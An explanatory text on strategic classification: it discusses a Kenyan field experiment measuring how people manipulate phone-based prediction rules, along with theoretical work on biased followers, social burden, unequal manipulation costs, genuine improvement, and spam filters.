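In most of the tests so far, a formula generated the other side's responses, often the same one the learner had assumed. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) describes an experiment in Nairobi in which real people responded to a published rule. The researchers knew of no earlier study that had put such a rule into use and measured how people manipulated it. An early version of the paper was titled *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, and the *American Economic Review* published the final one in 2026, according to EconPapers.

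### Paying people to use their phones differently

The experiment imitated digital credit, in which a lender's app records how people use their phones and an algorithm turns the data into a credit score. In 2018, about 27% of Kenyan adults had such a loan outstanding. One fraudster used 30 SIM cards to study a lender's approvals for several months, worked out the algorithm and took $30,000 in a day.

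The researchers' app ran in the background on the phones of 1,557 adults and recorded more than 1,000 features, such as calls, texts, battery level and the use of other apps. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so the app offered a weekly "challenge" with a cash reward instead.

In the first 19 weeks, some challenges required nothing, so the researchers could see how people normally used their phones. Others paid for a single behaviour, for example 12 shillings for each incoming call, up to 250 shillings. (A shilling was worth about one US cent.) The researchers chose the behaviour and the rate at random so they could measure each reward's effect. Some rates were negative, so participants lost money for each call or text.

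The model assumes that changing behaviour j by an amount Δ costs cⱼΔ²/2. A reward of βⱼ per unit then produces a change of βⱼ/cⱼ, as in the linear version of Brückner and Scheffer's game, but with a separate cost constant for each feature. The estimated cⱼ, in cents, was about 0.035 for outgoing texts and 0.48 for outgoing calls. One cent per item would produce about 29 extra texts a week but only two extra calls. Incoming calls, at 1.11, were harder to change than outgoing ones.

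Some people also found it easier than others to change their behaviour. It was 9% easier on average for those who described their technical skills as advanced. Including differences that the survey didn't explain, it was twice as easy for someone at the 90th percentile of ability to change their behaviour as for someone at the 10th.

### Why differences between people matter

The learner in this study predicts a number with a linear rule, α + β·x. If everyone could manipulate equally well, every prediction would rise by the same amount, and the learner could cancel the rise by lowering the constant α. Predictions become less accurate because some people manipulate more than others.

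Let γᵢ be person i's ability to manipulate, with an average of about 1. The person's prediction rises by γᵢ Σ βⱼ²/cⱼ, so the learner chooses α and β to minimise the average of

(yᵢ − α − β·xᵢ − γᵢ Σ βⱼ²/cⱼ)².

Once the rule is in use, the learner cannot observe γᵢ, so it averages over random draws from the estimated distribution.

Suppose a lender wants to predict a number y that equals x for everyone before manipulation, where x has mean 0 and variance 1. Half the people cannot change x, and the other half have a cost constant of 0.5. If the lender gives x a weight of 1, the second group raises x by 2. The lender can subtract 1 from all predictions, but each is still off by 1, so the mean squared error is 1. With a weight of 0.59, manipulation raises the predictions for the second group by only 0.70. The lender subtracts half of that from all predictions, and the mean squared error falls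 to 0.29, although the smaller weight fits the unaltered data less well. If everyone had a cost constant of 1 instead, the lender could keep the weight of 1, subtract 1 and make no errors.

### Results with real participants

In the last eight weeks, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed, for example, that they had a high income. The ordinary rule came from LASSO, a form of least squares that penalizes the absolute size of the weights. The robust rule also used the estimated costs. Both rules had at most three features so that people could read them on a small screen. Some participants learned only what the app was trying to guess. Others saw the formula and a calculator that showed what they would earn.

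For income, the ordinary rule subtracted 0.40 shillings for each outgoing text and added 0.63 for each outgoing call. The robust rule cut the text penalty to 0.11 but reduced the reward for calls only slightly, to 0.54. It also replaced incoming texts with texts sent or received in the evening, which were harder to change.

The table shows the root mean squared error in dollars, which measures the typical gap between what a rule paid people and what it should have paid them. The last two columns combine eight targets, including income, intelligence, marital status and the number of texts sent in a participant's first week.

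| | Income, ordinary rule | Income, robust rule | All targets, ordinary rule | All targets, robust rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, no incentives | 3.57 | 3.58 | 3.66 | 3.74 |
| Formula hidden | 3.55 | 3.53 | 3.78 | 3.71 |
| Formula shown | 3.68 | 3.48 | 4.64 | 4.13 |
| Formula shown, as the model predicted | 3.70 | 3.59 | 7.78 | 4.02 |

When participants could see the formula, the robust rule's error across all targets was $0.51, or 11%, lower than the ordinary rule's (p = 0.021). When they couldn't, the difference was 2% and not significant at the 5% level. Showing people the ordinary rule raised its error by 23%. Showing them the robust rule instead gave an error only 9.3% above that of the hidden ordinary rule.

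For income alone, the difference was not significant when participants were shown the formula (p = 0.495). The two groups had only 90 and 74 participants, and the participants had little reason to manipulate. Based on the estimated costs, a typical participant who best-responded to the ordinary income rule would have raised their payment by only about five cents.

The overall advantage probably depends a lot on the choice of targets. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) explain in the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* that they favoured targets for which the two rules differed enough, and admit that this tends to select rules that are sensitive to manipulation. Their pre-analysis plan did not include this criterion. One target was the number of texts someone had sent in an earlier week. Current texting is an obvious predictor of that number and one of the easiest behaviours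 to fake.

The predictions were weak from the start. Phone use explained less than 3% of the variation in income and in intelligence, so for these two targets, paying everyone the average amount would have increased the error on the training data by only about 1%. The payments also rose smoothly with each call or text, whereas lenders usually use a cut-off. Participants had only a week to work out a hidden rule, whereas the fraudster with the SIM cards worked one out over several months.

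### Other ways to learn the costs

An email provider already has a spam filter in use and can't expect spammers to sign up for an experiment. Björkegren and colleagues describe a version of their method for rules already in use, in which the learner makes small random changes to the weights and observes how behaviour changes. An email provider could do this, although spammers would have to notice which weights applied to them. This resembles learning through repeated play, except that the learner runs the experiment first and then computes the best rule from the estimated costs.

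Asking people to guess the costs is cheaper than measuring them. The researchers asked 171 people, including academics and online survey workers, how Kenyans would respond to each reward. The guesses had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs. The respondents estimated that outgoing calls were about 1.4 times as hard to change as outgoing texts, but in the experiment the ratio was about 14. In simulations, a rule based on the guesses still achieved about four fifths of the error reduction that the measured costs gave for income, though it made almost no difference for intelligence. This gives some support to Hardt and colleagues' hand-made cost table for Apontador, because even a rough ranking of costs can improve a rule.

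In simulations with the estimated costs, retraining did worse than the robust rule. It came close after about four rounds, but then got worse. For intelligence, it eventually did worse than the original rule.

### How people respond to a rule

Among participants who saw the formula, 75% of the estimated changes in behaviour across all the challenges were in the direction it rewarded, although only 17% were both in that direction and statistically significant. Among those who had to guess the formula, only 39% were in the rewarded direction. People who wanted to look like high earners made slightly fewer calls and sent more texts when the hidden formula rewarded the opposite, but these differences could easily be chance. Hiding the formula therefore protected it quite well, at least for a week.

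Even when people could see the formula, they did less damage than the model predicted. The model predicted an error of $7.78 for the ordinary rule across all targets, but the actual error was $4.64. For the robust rule, the prediction of $4.02 was much closer to the actual $4.13. The model was more useful for choosing a rule than for forecasting how badly a vulnerable one would do. Best response was a reasonable approximation for small rewards on single behaviours, where behaviour changed roughly in proportion to the reward, but people responded less to negative rewards than to positive ones.

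Some of the gap may come from people misreading the formula. *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh, 2025) models people who misjudge a classifier's weights and so put too much effort into some features and too little into others. User studies in the paper found evidence of such biases. These mistakes can help the learner, because a spammer who wastes effort on unimportant words is easier to block, but they can also harm it, because an honest applicant who makes the same mistake may not get a loan.

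### A follower with biases

In *Beyond Rational Illusion*, Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026) replace the rational follower with one based on prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed to describe how people make choices. According to the theory, people depart from rational choice in three ways: they give losses more weight than equal gains (loss aversion), judge outcomes against a personal reference point, and overweight small probabilities.

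In the earlier example with scores, acceptance is worth 2, each extra point costs 1, and people above 5 deserve acceptance. The best published cut-off is then 7. Suppose people feel the cost of a change twice as strongly as the benefit. They will raise their scores by at most one point, so a cut-off of 7 wrongly rejects those between 5 and 6, and the best cut-off is 6. Lv and colleagues call this error over-defence, because the cut-off of 7 allows for larger changes than people make.

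Under-defence is the opposite error. If people feel that acceptance is worth 3, those between 4 and 5 will also raise their scores to 7, and the learner wrongly accepts them. The harm comes from people crossing the boundary when they would rationally have stayed below it. Lv and colleagues describe under-defence as people overshooting the boundary, but with a single cut-off it makes no difference whether an applicant stops at 7 or goes on to 8.

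Loss aversion can produce either error. It makes people reluctant to bear the cost of a change, but Lv and colleagues also use it to explain why people who fear rejection change too much. A learner therefore can't decide from the theory alone whether to move the cut-off up or down, and needs data on how people respond. In Kenya, deductions changed behaviour less than rewards did, which doesn't obviously fit loss aversion, since losses should weigh more heavily. One possible reason is that someone who gets few calls has little room to get fewer.

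Lv and colleagues report that their classifier performed robustly on synthetic and real-world datasets under different kinds of bias, and that a classifier trained for rational followers performs worse as the biases become stronger. Such tests show that modeling the follower correctly helps, but not which biases people have when they face a classifier.

### Qualified people pay too

Everyone wants adapting to a filter to be difficult for spammers, but many applicants for a loan or a school place deserve to be accepted, so the burden of adapting matters too when it falls on them.

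*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2019) defines the social burden of a classifier as the average money or effort that people who deserve acceptance must spend to get it. The paper proves that any gain a learner makes by guarding against manipulation increases this burden.

If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 10 in the example, a cut-off of 5 puts no burden on deserving people, but 20% of all applicants get in without deserving it. A cut-off of 6 reduces this share to 10% and raises the average burden on deserving people to 0.1. With a cut-off of 7, the learner makes no errors and the average burden is 0.4. Moving the cut-off from 6 to 7 removes as many errors as moving it from 5 to 6, but adds three times as much to the burden, because more deserving people have to raise their scores and each has to raise theirs further.

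In Hardt and colleagues' game, the learner's payoff depends only on accuracy, not on this burden. The learner would therefore choose a cut-off of 7 even if the lower one saved applicants a lot of effort and caused very few extra errors.

Costs also differ between groups. Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2019), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, study a learner who faces two groups, one with higher costs than the other. The learner's best classifier wrongly accepts some members of the lower-cost group and wrongly rejects some members of the higher-cost group.

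Suppose an extra point costs 1 in the first group and 2 in the second. People in the first group can raise their scores by two points and those in the second by only one. A cut-off of 7 is right for the first group but excludes people between 5 and 6 in the second. A cut-off of 6 is right for the second group but admits people between 4 and 5 in the first. At 6.5, the learner makes some errors of both kinds. With separate cut-offs, it would make neither, but it would then treat people with the same score differently.

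Hu and colleagues show that trying to help the second group by paying part of its costs can leave both groups worse off and benefit only the learner. The learner can respond to the lower costs by raising the standard, so that people spend more effort to get the same result.

The differences that Björkegren and colleagues measured in Kenya suggest that people's unequal ability to manipulate a classifier is a practical problem. Their method can even reward people for being good at manipulation. If people who manipulate easily also tend to have the characteristic that the learner is looking for, manipulation is evidence of that characteristic, and the method tends to give more weight to features that are easy to change. This makes the predictions more accurate, but it penalises qualified people who don't know how to manipulate those features.

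### When the change is real

In the examples so far, people raised their scores without becoming more qualified, by keeping unread books in an attic or making phone calls to look rich. But a training course can make someone better at a job, and paying off debts can make a borrower more likely to repay the next loan. Whoever designs the classifier may want to encourage such changes.

Kleinberg and Raghavan modelled how people divide their effort between improvement and gaming. Their summary, *Designing Evaluation Rules That Are Robust to Strategic Behavior*, reports that if any reasonable rule can get people to invest in a given kind of effort, a simple linear rule can too.

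Suppose a student has one free hour. Studying raises both the exam and the homework mark by 2 points, while cheating in the exam raises only the exam mark, by 3, and copying raises only the homework mark, by 3. If only homework counts, copying raises the grade more than studying. If both count equally, an hour of study adds 2 points to the average, and an hour of cheating or copying adds 1.5. Studying is the best choice when the exam's weight is between one third and two thirds.

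If an hour of studying raised each mark by only 1 point, no weights would make studying the best choice. Half an hour of cheating and half an hour of copying would raise each mark by 1.5 points, so any rule that rewards higher marks would favour that over studying. The teacher would have to make cheating harder or find a better way to measure learning.

To encourage improvement, the learner has to know which changes cause better outcomes. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020), in *Strategic Classification Is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, show that designing good incentives for improvement is at least as hard as working out cause and effect. Children with more books at home may do better at school because reading helps, or because educated parents own more books. Past applications may look the same in both cases, but rewarding book ownership helps children only in the first. The Kenya experiment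 used random rewards to measure how easily people could change their phone use, but a test of improvement would also have to measure how their incomes changed afterwards.

In *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*, Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by assuming that people who change their features become like those who had these features from the start. Under this assumption, if 84% of borrowers with a certain score repay their loans, so will 84% of those who raise their score to that level.

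They prove that, with a single score, the best cut-off then lies between the ordinary one and the one for pure manipulation, or equals one of them. Suppose scores are again spread evenly, acceptance is worth 2, and raising a score by one point costs 1. The probability of repayment follows a logistic curve and is 27% at a score of 4, 50% at 5 and 73% at 6. The best cut-off is 5 if nobody responds to it, 7 if people's changes are only cosmetic, and about 6.7 if the changes are real. With real changes, a cut-off of 5 would be too low because everyone who adapted would stop at 5, where half of borrowers default. With a cut-off of 6.7, they would improve to a score at which 84% repay. A cut-off of 7 would turn away some people just below 5 who could have become good borrowers.

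A lender who doesn't know how repayment depends on the score can therefore use the cut-off for manipulation as a stand-in. Shrivastava and colleagues show that this is a better guide than the ordinary cut-off. They also prove that if a learner knows how features relate to outcomes, the number of examples it needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of features.

When the model has several features, the cost of changing each one is proportional to the amount of change. Everyone who adapts therefore puts all their effort into the feature with the highest weight per unit of cost, which matters to anyone who wants to steer improvement. If a test-preparation course raises scores at a lower cost than real coursework, every applicant who adapts will choose the course. The model then assumes that the course improves applicants as much as its correlation with success suggests, an assumption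 Miller and colleagues warn about. The experiments use synthetic and semi-synthetic data, so they cannot show whether real people would improve in this way.

### What a spam filter owes to legitimate senders

The designer of a spam filter has no reason to spare spammers effort or expense. When the filter makes disguise harder, fewer spammers will find it worthwhile. Spammers have no claim to be delivered, so their wasted effort adds nothing to the social burden, which includes only those who deserve acceptance.

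Legitimate mail, such as a shop's newsletter or a charity's appeal, can share many words with spam. A filter that blocks borderline messages in anticipation of disguises forces the senders of such mail to rewrite it. The payoffs in Dalvi and colleagues' model heavily penalize the filter for blocking a legitimate message, but not for the work a sender does to get one through.

Spam may also reverse the advantage that makes a strict cut-off work. In the example with scores, deserving people can reach 7 because they start closer to it and each point takes everyone the same effort. Spammers with software that rewrites text automatically may need much less effort than a small charity. If each point takes undeserving people half as much effort, they can raise their scores by 4. The cut-off must then be 9 to keep them all out, which also excludes deserving people who start between 5 and 7. A learner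 who counts only blocked spam would not notice that these people had been excluded.

A provider can reduce this burden by giving weight to features that are easy for legitimate senders to acquire but hard for spammers, such as a long record of mail that recipients wanted. Some changes by legitimate senders are real improvements. If a shop stops sending its newsletter to people who never asked for it, its mail becomes more welcome as well as more likely to arrive, whereas replacing "offer" with a less suspicious word only makes the same mail harder to classify.
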